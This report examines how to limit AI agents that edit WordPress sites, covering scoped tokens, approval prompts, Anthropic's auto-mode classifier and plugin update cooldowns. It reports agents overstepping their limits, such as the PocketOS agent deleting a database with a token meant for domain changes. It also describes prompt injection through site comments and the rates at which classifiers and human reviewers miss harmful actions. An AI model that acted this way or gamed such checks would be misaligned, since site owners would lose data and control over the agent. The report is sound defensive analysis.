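Suppose the owner has switched on only the ability to update pages. A thief who steals an OAuth token for her Administrator account can update pages but can't install plugins. A thief who steals the Application Password for a separate Editor account can bypass the plugin and do anything an Editor can do through the REST API, including deleting pages. The stolen Editor credential therefore allows more, even though Editor is the weaker role. The owner could probably avoid this by approving the OAuth connection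 while logged in as the Editor.

### A token for one task

A service can also issue a token for a single task. For the bakery, the token might allow only edits to the contact page for the next 15 minutes. The token the PocketOS agent used was meant for changing web domains. The agent couldn't have used it to delete the database if it had allowed only those changes or had expired when that job was done.

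Token expiry also protects a company from its own mistakes. When Cline's team deleted the wrong token, the exposed one stayed active. A one-hour token would have expired on its own, and an attacker would have had to steal a new one.

Someone has to set the token's limits before the agent starts. This is easy for "change the opening hours to 8 to 4" but nearly impossible for "go through the new comments and deal with whatever they raise". For the second instruction, they must either predict which pages the comments will concern or issue a token so broad that it offers little protection. If a language model makes the prediction, it may get the limits wrong too.

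Progent similarly checks each tool call, including its inputs, against rules about what the task allows. In a limited test of defences against prompt injection, it let through fewer than one in twenty attacks.

A low attack rate is only half of what an owner needs to know, because rules that refused every call would reduce it to zero and leave the agent unable to work. Small errors in the rules also add up over a long task. If the rules wrongly block 2 percent of the calls that an agent needs, independently of each other, the chance that a task of ten calls goes through is:

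0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one task in five would then fail or need help, even though the rules correctly allow 98 percent of the necessary calls. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, about one in twenty would. An owner whose agent keeps stopping will be tempted to widen its permissions, so a limit has to be accurate as well as strict to last.

### Reading widely and writing narrowly

Restricting what an agent can read may cause mistakes. The agent at Wbcom Designs broke the pictures in ten posts because it didn't know that the posts used them twice. An agent that can see only the contact page can't know that the phone number on it belongs to a synced pattern used on 39 other pages. With wider read access, it could warn the owner or suggest an edit that affects only the page she mentioned.

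This is an argument for separating the two kinds of access. The agent gets an account that can read most of the site but can't write to it, and a different program makes the changes. On the bakery's site, the process could work like this:

1. The agent reads the contact page and checks which other pages use the same patterns and templates.
2. It produces a proposal that names the page and gives the old text and the new text.
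3. A conventional program checks that the page is on a list of pages the agent may change, that the old text is still there, and that the edit doesn't alter a shared object.
4. If the proposal passes, the program makes the edit from its own account, whose password the agent never sees.

If the text has changed since the agent read it, the program rejects the proposed edit and the agent has to read the page again. This prevents the agent from, for example, replacing a phone number that an employee has just corrected with the old one.

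Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and many reports from practice, supports the principle behind this design. She argues that the damage an agent can cause depends on its actual capabilities, and that "a warning in the prompt removes none of" them. She also describes a worker program that has lost its authority over a job without being notified. The program acts correctly on the information it has, so only a check at the system it tries to change can stop its outdated edit. Passing that check shows only that a worker is allowed to submit a change, and the change may still be wrong.

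Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority gradually, one class of action at a time, and judging each class only on evidence from that class. By this rule, 500 correct updates to opening hours would be a reason to supervise the bakery's agent less on such updates, but not to let it edit templates, where it would face different problems and a mistake would reach every page.

Letting an agent read more of a site also carries risks, because the agent encounters more planted text and may copy private information into a proposal for a public page. The shop abilities in *Agent Abilities for MCP*, for example, can give access to customers' names, email addresses and postal addresses. An agent that maintains pages needs to know how the pages are connected, but it doesn't need customer records. WordPress's new abilities similarly leave out sensitive fields unless the account has permission to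 see them.

The separation also depends on how well the program's rules screen proposals. A program that carried out every proposal would give the agent back the write access that the owner had withheld. Building a program with good rules is probably not worth the trouble for a bakery, where a limited account with one or two abilities switched on would prevent most of the serious damage. The extra work is much easier to justify for an agency with 200 client sites, where one wrong edit to a shared theme can reach 10,000 pages.

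Even good rules can't block every harmful change. Suppose a stranger's comment leads the agent to propose a new phone number for the contact page. The page is on the permitted list, the old number matches, and the edit affects no shared object, so the program publishes the stranger's number. To prevent this, either the program needs a trusted copy of the number to compare, or somebody who knows the bakery's number needs to check the change before it is published.

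## Review before a change goes live

Reviewing changes before they go live gives the bakery's owner a chance to spot a stranger's phone number that automatic checks missed. It also takes time she hoped to save by using an agent, so review works best when it focuses on the few changes that could do real harm.

### What a reviewer sees

With a confirmation prompt, the agent describes an action and waits for approval. The owner reads something like "I'll change the opening hours on the contact page to 8 to 4", which is enough to catch a wrong page or time. She can't catch anything the description leaves out, such as the hidden deletion that broke the pictures in ten posts at Wbcom Designs.

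A draft lets the owner review the finished post instead of a plan, so she will probably notice clumsy wording or a missing picture before publishing it. She is less likely to notice a false claim that sounds right, or a setting that doesn't appear on the page, such as one that hides it from search engines. Drafts also protect only new material, because edits to a public page or a shared footer normally take effect at once.

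Some vendors avoid this problem by having the agent work on a copy. Respira's WordPress plugin for agents duplicates a page, lets the agent edit the duplicate and replaces the live page only after a person approves. WPVibe, a competing plugin, similarly lets users draft and preview theme changes before publishing them. The reviewer sees the page much as visitors would. That matters because, as Respira points out, a mistake in a page's layout data often produces a blank section and no error message.

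A preview doesn't reveal faults on pages that nobody opens. In the 200-site example, a preview of the dentist's home page would look perfect. Copies also go out of date. If an employee corrects the live page while the copy is waiting for approval, publishing the copy may bring the old text back.

A second person may know something that the first doesn't. At the agency, the colleague who maintains the shared theme would probably recognise the footer file and object. WordPress's roles offer a simple way to require a second person for new posts. A Contributor can draft posts but can't publish them, as PPC Land notes, so if an agent has a Contributor account, somebody else has to publish its posts. WordPress enforces this limit even if the agent claims to have permission. However, Contributors can't edit pages or published posts, so this method doesn't help with updating opening hours. A bakery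 with one owner may also have nobody else to ask, whereas Amazon can require two reviews of an important change.

Automated checks run the same way on every change, but they find only the kinds of problems they were programmed to find. WPVibe checks the syntax of a theme's PHP code, which catches files that PHP can't read. The dentist's new link would pass this check because it is valid code. A link checker would find the problem only if it visited the other 199 sites.

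### Who enforces WordPress.com's confirmation

WordPress.com requires an agent to describe every change and wait for the user's approval. According to the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* as of March 2026, the agent then includes the user's answer in its tool call as a value named `user_confirmed`.

The server requires that value, but the agent fills it in, and the reference describes no way for the server to check that a person approved. The server should refuse an agent that forgets the value, but an agent that misreads the owner's answer or obeys planted text can still supply it. The owner therefore depends on the model and its client, the program in which she talks to it, to ask for her approval. The documented design doesn't prevent the agent from acting autonomously, although PPC Land wrote that the approval requirement does so at the protocol level.

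The rules on what the agent must show her are stricter for deletions than for edits. Before it deletes a post, the agent has to fetch and display the title. Before it deletes a category or tag, which WordPress can't restore from the trash, it has to send a second confirmation value. The reference doesn't require it to show the old text beside the new before an update. A comparison on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, also found no documented before-and-after view, though the comparison's author makes a rival plugin.

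This often puts the most protection where the owner of a live site needs it least. A deleted post stays in the trash for 30 days, whereas an update to a published page reaches visitors immediately. The reference describes updates as only partially reversible because the previous values are lost. WordPress keeps old versions of posts and pages, so the warning matters most for things like captions and category names. A new caption appears wherever the site uses the image, and a new web address for a category can break existing links to it.

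MainWP makes a dashboard for managing many WordPress sites. When an agent asks to delete something, MainWP's server performs a trial run and returns a preview of what the deletion would affect, along with a one-time token. To go ahead, the agent must send the token back within five minutes. The server accepts it only for the same operation with the same inputs, so an agent can't use a preview that lists two plugins to delete ten.

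MainWP acknowledges that a faulty client could still treat "hmm, maybe" as a yes, or report a yes that nobody gave. The token proves that the server produced a preview, but not that a person read it. It would be safer to send the owner's answer to the server without passing it through the model. Respira does something close to this by having the reviewer open the draft and decide in WordPress's administration screens.

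WordPress's MCP Adapter may eventually make this easier for other developers. According to *The MCP Adapter Plugin is Now Available on WordPress.Org*, version 0.7.0 lets some tools request input through the client. A developer could use this to have the client's software show the owner the question, so that asking her no longer depends on the model. The server would still have to rely on the client to return her real answer.

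### Approvals in WordPress's AI plugin

WordPress's developers also publish an experimental plugin called AI, which adds writing and editing functions to the administration screens. *What's new in AI 0.9.0 (7 MAY 2026)?* (2026) describes a Content Resizing feature that shortens, expands or rephrases a passage and shows the original text and the new version in a window. This window is the nearest thing to a system for approving edits, which the release notes don't describe. The release also added a feature that can send suspicious comments to a moderator, and a command that writes alt text for a large number of images. The notes mention no review step for the alt text command.

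Version 1.0.0, released twelve days later, added Connector Approvals. *What's new in AI 1.0.0 (19 MAY 2026)?* (2026) explains that this feature lets administrators decide which plugins may use the site's connections to AI services. It protects the owner's account with a company such as OpenAI from unapproved plugins, but it doesn't check what approved plugins write on the site.

The plugin's directory page, *AI*, says that nothing happens automatically without users' approval, because they have to start each function themselves. This gives users real control over a single headline, since they pick from the suggestions. But someone who starts a job on 500 images approves the descriptions before they exist.

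### How closely people read

Checking the 500 descriptions afterwards is slow. If it takes 20 seconds to compare each description with its image, the whole set takes about 2.8 hours. SiteGround advertises that its agent can fill in more than 800 fields for 200 product images in an afternoon. At the same pace, a reviewer would need almost four and a half hours to check them, which is another afternoon. That is still much less than the week and a half SiteGround estimates for doing the job by hand.

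The owner could instead check a random sample of 50 of the 500 descriptions, which would take about 17 minutes. If the agent has misunderstood the task and 50 of the 500 are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. If only five are wrong, the sample will miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works well for finding repeated mistakes but poorly for finding rare ones. Missing a few errors is usually acceptable for alt text, but it would not be for prices.

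Confirmation prompts are quicker to read than 500 descriptions, but they arrive one after another in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved 93 percent of requests. By August, the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of the time when it came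 after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a shop owner would probably be more careful with her own site. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes didn't change. Part of the decline may occur because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of the later data.

Users treat longer proposals differently, and they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read a request when they have a real decision to make. One plan for reorganising a shop's categories may get more attention than forty separate prompts to approve the edits.

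### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. Some low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip this step. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

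A classifier can be wrong in both directions, and Anthropic tested the two kinds of error on different sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 0.4% | |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went too far | | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | | 11% |

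If an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten of them go too far, the first two rows imply about four needless blocks and one or two harmful actions that get through. The 17 percent is uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but the first pass alone, which missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions, blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones.

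In the experiment, the classifier did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a distracted person adds little protection as a second reviewer.

The classifier compares less favourably when the user's request is vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test on ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 percent of safe ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own data, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The dentist's footer could cause the same error, because the client did ask for a new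 contact link and a classifier might treat that as permission to edit the file behind 200 sites.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Changing a theme that 200 live businesses share surely counts as high-stakes.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for subscribers to several plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. WordPress.com still instructs agents to ask for approval, and Anthropic promises people who add the WordPress.com connection that "Every change is confirmed by you." But when a site relies entirely on the client and the model to get the owner's approval, a change to the client can weaken the site's review without any change to the site.

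### What a good request contains

If people read only a few requests carefully, each of those should contain what they need to decide. For an edit to a live site, that means the exact difference between the old and new versions, the number of pages or sites that depend on the object, and whether anyone can undo the change. The agent in the 200-site example might have asked, "Shall I update the contact link in the footer to /visit-us?" An employee who had just passed on the dentist's request would naturally say yes. A better request would contain this:

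| Information | Footer edit |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | In the shared theme's footer file, the "Contact" link changes from /contact to /visit-us |
| Reach requested | 1 site, 50 pages |
| Actual reach | 200 live sites, up to 10,000 pages |
| Reversal | Possible by restoring the old file, but until then the link will be broken on 199 sites |

Almost anyone who expected to change one site would stop on seeing that the change would affect 200. The employee could then tell the agent to make the change in the site editor, where it would affect only the dentist's site.

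A conventional program should determine what an edit will affect, because an agent that has misjudged this will repeat the mistake in its request for approval. On a multisite network, the program can count the sites that use the theme. For a synced pattern, it can search the stored pages for the pattern's ID. If the agent at PocketOS had needed approval, it would have asked to delete a staging volume. A request built from the server's own records could have shown the reviewer that the volume held the live database and its backups.

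The program also has to count the items that a change affects indirectly. WPVibe's approval request includes the number of items an action will affect. If that number covered only the objects the agent edits, the request would show the footer change as one file and give the employee no reason to worry.

Current products often require a user's confirmation based on what a change destroys, regardless of how far it spreads. WordPress VIP's list of agent tools requires the user to explicitly confirm the deletion of a tag, even if the tag appears on only one post. The list mentions no such requirement for updates to a footer or a synced pattern, although it notes that edits to a synced pattern spread everywhere the site uses it.

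### Whether reversible edits need approval

The maker of WPVibe defends a simpler rule in Search Engine Journal. The plugin requires approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting a user or uninstalling a plugin, but not for reversible ones. An edited post keeps its earlier version and an ordinary deletion goes to the trash, so the owner can undo either.

Anthropic's experiment gives this argument some support. If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, each unnecessary prompt makes them more likely to approve a dangerous request. An owner who never has to confirm a corrected typo may pay more attention when the agent asks to delete a customer's account.

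But a reversible mistake does harm until somebody reverses it, and the amount depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose every site in the agency's network has five visitors an hour and somebody notices a mistake after two hours. By then, a wrong link on one site has reached 5 × 2 = 10 visitors, while the broken footer link has reached 199 × 5 × 2 = 1,990. Either mistake takes one correction to fix, so a rule based only on reversibility treats them alike.

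Some effects also outlast the correction. Restoring an old price, for example, doesn't cancel the orders that customers placed at the wrong one.

Since version 6.3 of its dashboard, MainWP has required the same preview and token for plugin and theme updates as for deletions. Agents could previously run these updates without either, even though the company warned that a bad update could break a site. The change is reasonable for a product that manages many sites at once, because one call can update all of them.

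WPVibe's rule suits most edits to a single page, and adding a limit on the number of pages affected would fix its main weakness. An agent could correct a typo without asking, but would need approval for anything irreversible and for any edit that affects more than, say, ten pages. Changing the bakery's phone number is reversible and may affect only one page, but a stranger who replaced it could answer the bakery's calls until somebody noticed. The owner should therefore confirm every change to a phone number, a price or payment details.

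## Delayed and gradual release of updates

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a bad change, and an update channel can then carry it to thousands of sites. The channel's operator can limit the damage with a cooldown or a staged rollout. A cooldown is a fixed wait between publishing a release and distributing it, which gives people and scanning programs time to examine the code. In a staged rollout, a small group of sites gets the release first, and the rest get it if no fault appears.

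Cooldowns and staged rollouts help find different faults. Someone who examines the code during a cooldown may find a backdoor that nobody has used yet. A staged rollout can reveal that a plugin clashes with an unusual theme, which few people would predict from the code, but the fault has to occur on some real sites first.

### Why WordPress.org began to hold releases

Until 5 June 2026, WordPress.org distributed each new version of a plugin as soon as its author published it. Its Plugins Team reviewed a plugin before admitting it to the directory but did not routinely review later versions. This let the buyer of Essential Plugin send a backdoor to existing customers as an ordinary update.

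The Plugins Team was already struggling to keep up with new plugins. According to its *Update on the status of the team – June 2026* and an earlier call for volunteers, developers used to submit 100 to 150 plugins a week. Weekly submissions passed 300 by the end of 2025 and reached about 700 in May 2026. The queue peaked at roughly 1,050 plugins in mid-April, before new reviewers and AI-assisted checks helped the team clear it. Coding agents are the most likely cause of the growth, since they let people with little programming experience produce a plugin, but the figures don't show how developers wrote their code.

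Updates are even more numerous. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress and runs Automattic, counted more than 3,000 commits, or saved changes, to the plugin directory in one day. Not every commit is a release, but at ten minutes each, a person would need more than 500 hours to read them all.

In *Protect The Shire*, Mullenweg (2026) announced that every new release would wait up to 24 hours. He cited the Essential Plugin attack, similar attacks on other software directories, and the rapid improvement of AI models, which could help attackers but could also review code while the human team slept. He expected 2026 to be a year of tension between updating quickly and holding back, both for the sake of security. He thought the wait might eventually shrink to minutes.

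Plugin authors had been able to choose a 24-hour delay since August 2025, but it held back only automatic updates. In June 2026, webhosting.today reported that owners could still install a new version immediately from their dashboard. That appears to be wrong for the new cooldown, because *Automated security review for plugin releases* (Perez, 2026) says it also covers one-click updates. Owners who don't want to wait have to download the new version from the directory and install it by hand.

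The delay soon became shorter. *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse* (Rafaela, 2026) reports measurements by the security firm Patchstack. The daily median delay was 24.2 to 24.5 hours from 7 to 15 July, then fell to between 6.6 and 6.8 hours on 16 July. In September, Perez gave the official figure as six hours.

### The backdoor of 28 July

The clearest evidence for the cooldown comes from Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. On 28 July, someone added a backdoor to it, probably after gaining access to the developer's account. Wordfence (2026) found that anyone who sent a site one request containing a certain token would be logged in as an administrator. The token was in the plugin's public code, so any attacker could find and use it.

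According to Wordfence, the backdoor entered the plugin at 08:42 US Eastern time, and the firm's AI agent, PRISM, reported it at 10:33. Wordfence's staff confirmed the finding and notified WordPress.org at 10:43. The Plugins Team closed the plugin at 11:09, 2 hours and 27 minutes after the backdoor appeared. The release was still in its cooldown, so WordPress.org never offered it to any site as an update.

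Rafaela cautions that nobody can prove the hold prevented the damage, since WordPress.org may simply have acted fast. But a fast response alone would not have protected every site. Under the old rules, the release would have started spreading at 08:42. If sites check for updates at evenly spread times over 12 hours, about 20 percent of those with automatic updates would have received it by 11:09. That is about 4,000 sites if all 20,000 had automatic updates on.

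The hold did not cover every way of installing the update. Wordfence advised owners to uninstall the plugin. The plugin's developer objected in a comment that this advice spread needless fear, since no user had received the backdoor. Wordfence replied that some owners might have updated manually or through a third party.

WordPress.org's own automated review had also detected the backdoor and given it a high score, Perez writes, but at that time a high score didn't stop a release unless someone on the team acted on it. If nobody had acted before the cooldown ended, WordPress.org would have distributed the backdoor. The shorter cooldown made this more likely, because the team could be asleep for all six hours and an attacker can choose when to publish. Perez gives this incident as the reason for automatic blocking, which he announced on 9 September.

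### How the automated review works

During the cooldown, several AI models and Jetpack Scan, Automattic's malware scanner, analyse the changes in each release. The system cross-checks their results and gives each finding a risk score. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the release and emails everyone who can publish new versions of the plugin. According to WordPress.org's handbook page *Automated Security Review*, the email lists the file and line behind each finding. Sites continue to receive the previous version until the author resolves the problem, even after the cooldown ends.

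An author can appeal against a false alarm, but Perez says that publishing a corrected version is almost always faster. The corrected version must also go through review and cooldown, so a false alarm usually delays the release by at least another six hours. If the blocked release was meant to fix a vulnerability, sites stay vulnerable during the delay. Perez says, without giving error rates, that cross-checking keeps false alarms low.

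The score reflects risk, not intent, so an accidental weakness can score as high as malware. This makes the review useful for releases that agents write, where most security holes are probably accidents. Xakep's *В WordPress появится автоматизированная проверка плагинов* (2026), a report in a Russian computer security magazine, lists code patterns that can raise the score, including operations that don't check the user's permissions and code that downloads and runs more code.

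A release can pass this review and still do harm. For example, a plugin update that put a broken contact link on 200 sites would probably get a low risk score, because a broken link doesn't create a security hole.

### Security fixes also wait

The cooldown delays good releases as much as bad ones. This matters most for security fixes, because anyone can download the new version from the directory as soon as its author publishes it. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the weakness while the site owner's dashboard still shows the old version as the latest. Rafaela found that the public page for AcyMailing, an email plugin, listed version 10.11.1 while WordPress.org's update service was still offering 10.11.0. The newer version fixed a flaw that gave strangers access to the site's database.

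Patchstack recorded when authors marked a version as ready, when people could download it and when the update service began to offer it. Across 114 releases, the median delay was 24.4 hours. Security fixes waited as long as routine changes, before and after the wait was shortened in July. Over 17 days, 81 releases that fixed publicly catalogued vulnerabilities went through the cooldown, 49 of them under the longer wait. Thirty had a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, and nine scored 9 or more.

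Those fixes were for 79 plugins with about 9.9 million installations in total. Rafaela compares this with the 20,000 installations of the video plugin and calls the benefit "a rounding error". The comparison is weak because the 9.9 million include sites that were not running a vulnerable version, and Patchstack looked for attacks during the waits and found none. The video plugin's release, by contrast, would have put a working backdoor on every site that installed it. The cooldown also protects sites that use plugins with millions of users, but nobody can count those sites as "saved" until an attacker tries to use one of the plugins.

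The danger is real, although Patchstack has a commercial reason to stress it, since it sells protection for sites that haven't yet installed a fix. Rafaela's article ends by offering hosting companies 30 free days of that protection. Patchstack puts the median time to mass exploitation at five hours for heavily exploited vulnerabilities, which is shorter than the present cooldown. That figure excludes the many vulnerabilities that attackers ignore. In July, Patchstack recorded attacks on a flaw in WordPress itself 90 minutes after the corrected version came out, though the cooldown doesn't apply to WordPress's own updates.

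If update checks are evenly spread, as assumed above, a site with automatic updates and no cooldown gets a fix after roughly six hours on average. The measured delays add to that time, but they also reduce how far a bad release spreads before somebody withdraws it.

| Measured delay | Average time until a site gets a fix | Bad release withdrawn after 2 h 27 min | Bad release withdrawn after 12 h |
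|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | reaches 20% of sites | reaches 100% |
| 6.8 hours | 12.8 hours | reaches none | reaches 43% |
| 24.4 hours | 30.4 hours | reaches none | reaches none |

The shorter delay would have been enough on 28 July, and it gets fixes to sites more than 17 hours sooner than the longer one. However, it gives much less protection when nobody notices a bad release for half a day. Automatic blocking reduces this weakness, but only for releases that the review identifies as dangerous.

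Rafaela proposes that WordPress.org exempt confirmed security fixes or speed up their review. The September rules do neither. The handbook applies the same cooldown to every release, and the Plugins Team's blog showed no later change as of 24 November. An exemption would need independent confirmation that the release is a fix, because an attacker could otherwise describe a backdoor as an urgent security update.

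Releasing every fix as soon as the automated review finishes would also be risky, because outside researchers would have no time to catch what WordPress.org's own system misses. Mullenweg hopes for a wait of a few minutes, but Wordfence needed almost two hours to find the backdoor on 28 July.

Some hosts protect their customers' sites while they wait for an update. Los Angeles Times' *Kinsta Adds Patchstack Vulnerability Protection to Every WordPress Site* (2026), based on text from the hosting company Kinsta, describes a firewall that blocks attacks on known weaknesses before a site has the fix. Such a firewall is useful even without a cooldown because, by Patchstack's count, 46 percent of 2025's WordPress vulnerabilities had no vendor fix when they were disclosed.

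In *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?*, Robertson (2026) argues that owners should be able to see which version WordPress.org is offering them and who can review a decision to hold a release. She works for a hosting company and helps run FAIR, a project for distributing WordPress software by other routes, so she has an interest in the answer. Her request is reasonable, because an owner who knew that a fix was waiting could install it by hand or switch the plugin off for six hours.

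### Releases from other channels

WordPress.org's cooldown covers only the plugins and themes it distributes. The cooldown would not have stopped the malicious release of Smart Slider 3 Pro, which came from the vendor's own update servers.

A cooldown on a vendor's channel can also fail if it counts from a version's release and the files change later. Version 3.0.123 of Rank Math SEO PRO, a paid plugin, came out on 7 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *When The Wordpress Plugin Update Is The Security Risk*, some copies that customers downloaded under the same version number between 20:02 UTC on 15 October and 07:12 the next morning contained malware. A cooldown of 24 hours, or even a week, would have ended before the malicious copies appeared. To catch them, the vendor would have had to restart the cooldown whenever the files changed, or give sites a way to check that their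 copy matched the original.

### Trying a release on a few sites first

Smartphone app stores have long let developers release an update to a small share of users before everyone else. *Phased releases and roll-outs of plugins* (Mullenweg, June 2025) proposed the same for WordPress plugins. Whether this catches a fault before the full release depends on how many sites are in the first group and how common the fault is.

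Suppose a fault appears on a share *p* of all sites. A randomly chosen site avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such sites all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one site in the first group shows the fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5 percent of sites, a first group of 10 sites has about a 40 percent chance of revealing it, and a group of 45 has about a 90 percent chance. A group of 45 would still be enough for that 90 percent chance if nearly half a million more sites were waiting for the release.

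The first group of sites must be a fair sample, however. The hypothetical agent that changed a shared footer for the dentist tested only the dentist's site, which was the only site where the new link worked. The first group should therefore include sites for which nobody requested the change.

Somebody also has to report the fault. On the same ticket, the WordPress developer dd32 worried that authors may hear nothing if 5 percent of sites get a release, a tenth of those sites have a problem, and a tenth of the affected owners report it. Replacing *p* with *p* × *r* in the formula accounts for this, where *r* is the chance that the owner of an affected site reports the fault. The table shows how many sites the first group needs for a 90 percent chance of at least one report.

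| Sites with the fault | Every affected site reports | One in ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 230 |
| 5% | 45 | 460 |
| 1% | 230 | 2,302 |

Dd32's concern applies mainly to small plugins. With 1,000 updating sites, a 5 percent group contains 50 sites and has only about a 39 percent chance of producing a report in his example. With 10,000 updating sites, the group contains 500 and the chance is over 99 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a single complaint may not convince an author that the release is at fault.

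Another contributor, azaozz, suggested a first group of 3,000 to 4,000 sites instead of a percentage. The formula supports this, because a plugin with five million users doesn't need 250,000 of them to test a release. But dd32 pointed out that WordPress.org would have to record which sites it had offered each update. His alternative calculates each site's place in the queue from its web address, the plugin's name and the version number. A site keeps the same place throughout one release but gets a new one for the next, so the same owners aren't always first.

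Staged rollouts are slow on WordPress because most sites check for updates only twice a day. A one-hour stage would end before most of its sites had checked, so dd32 thought each stage should last about 12 hours and favoured plans of 3.5 or five days. ariel.k (2025), a developer of a plugin with millions of installations, proposed releasing updates to 10, 25, 50 and then 100 percent of sites on four successive days, but releasing security fixes immediately. A four-day rollout would delay fixes for most sites far longer than the cooldown does.

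WordPress.org's first version, which dd32 added in July 2025, had no such stages and only delayed automatic updates by 24 hours, for plugin authors who chose it. Site owners could still update by hand, so those who did became an informal first group. The delay came with no new way for them to report problems, and beccawitz (2025), writing from the perspective of the large plugin Elementor, asked for a way to stop a release during the 24 hours. The 2026 cooldown also holds back one-click updates, which removes most of that informal group. The cooldown gives reviewers time to read the code, but few real sites run the release before WordPress.org offers it to everyone.

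Other parts of the WordPress ecosystem release updates in stages. WordPress.org releases new versions of WordPress itself to a percentage of sites at a time, according to a contributor to the ticket. svovaf (2025) wrote that Freemius, a company that helps developers sell plugins, had offered staged rollouts for about five years. The plugin maker Dynamic.ooo spreads many of its releases over several hours. This gives it some chance to stop a serious fault, but a problem that owners take a day to notice will already have reached everyone.

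### Faults that appear later

Neither waiting nor staging helps much if a fault stays inactive until the release has reached every site. The backdoor in Essential Plugin's software did nothing for eight months, so a 24-hour cooldown would have ended without complaints. During a four-day rollout, the share of sites with visible damage, *p*, would have been zero, and the formula would have given a zero chance of discovery for a first group of any size.

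Accidental bugs can also stay dormant during a gradual release. Suppose an agent writes a plugin update that miscalculates delivery charges on public holidays. If the shop's owner starts releasing it in early November, the first group may use it for weeks without an error. The update then goes out to everyone, and every customer is charged the wrong amount for delivery at Christmas.

Reading the code is the only step that might find such a fault in time, because the faulty instructions are present before they run. Review is harder if the release only fetches its instructions from a server, where the attacker can change them later. A reviewer can then see that the plugin can run outside code, one of the patterns on Xakep's list, but not what that code will do in eight months.

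### Edits that bypass the update channel

Most changes that agents make to a live site, such as edits to pages, templates and settings, never pass through an update channel. WordPress.org's cooldown and automated review apply only to releases, so they do not cover these changes or an agent's edits to a plugin's files on the server. They would cover a plugin that an agent writes and publishes in the directory.

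Plugins such as Respira delay an edit until a person approves it, but the approved page then goes to all visitors at once, so this is review rather than a staged rollout.

An agency can release direct edits to its clients' sites in stages. If its 200 sites share one theme file, a change to that file affects all of them, so the agency can install a second copy of the theme, edit the copy, and move ten sites to it. A program can then test every link on those ten sites before the agency moves the rest. Automated testing raises *r*, the chance of a report, to nearly 1 for faults that a program can identify definitively, such as broken links. To detect such a fault on 5 percent of sites, the agency would then need a group of 45 sites instead of 460.

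A single small site can release an update gradually only by showing it to a share of its visitors first. Suppose a bakery's site has five visitors an hour and shows a new menu page to one in ten of them. It would take 90 hours for 45 people to see the page. If it fails on the phones of 5 percent of visitors, about two of those 45 would have trouble, and most people who have trouble would probably leave without telling anyone. The owner would learn more by opening the page on two or three different phones as soon as the agent has changed it.

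## Stopping an agent and undoing its changes

If the bakery's owner opens the new menu page on her phone and finds it blank, she should stop the agent before restoring the old version. Otherwise the agent may find its page gone and publish it again, and it may be making the same mistake elsewhere. Once the agent is stopped, she can find everything it changed, restore what needs restoring and check for damage that the restoration didn't fix.

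### Limits that work before anyone notices

None of this begins until somebody notices a problem, which may take hours. A rate limit, which restricts how many changes an agent can make in a given time, reduces the damage until then. So does a limit on the number of objects that one task can change. Take the earlier example of an agent that makes 600 edits an hour, one in a hundred of them wrong, and an owner who notices after two hours:

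| Limit | Edits in two hours | Wrong edits on average | Rewriting 1,200 product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 12 | takes 2 hours |
| 60 edits an hour | 120 | 1.2 | takes 20 hours |
| 50 objects per task | 50 | 0.5 | takes 24 separate tasks |

The rate limit helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. If nobody looks for 20 hours, the agent finishes the job and makes all 12 mistakes. The task limit works no matter how long the owner takes to notice, because the agent stops after 50 edits and waits for a new request. But the service has to enforce it, since an agent that can start its own tasks could split one large job into 24 small ones.

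A limit on an agent's changes should count every page or site that depends on the edited object, as a good approval request does. Otherwise, an edit to a shared footer would count as only one change.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something similar for deletions. It adds up everything a task would delete and cancels the task if the total exceeds a set limit. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to use, but the command would have deleted more files than the limit, so the system discarded the deletions before they took effect.

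### Cutting off access

Revoking an agent's access token is a more dependable way to stop it than closing the chat window, because the service then refuses any request made with that token. Some agents run on a company's servers and continue after the window is closed.

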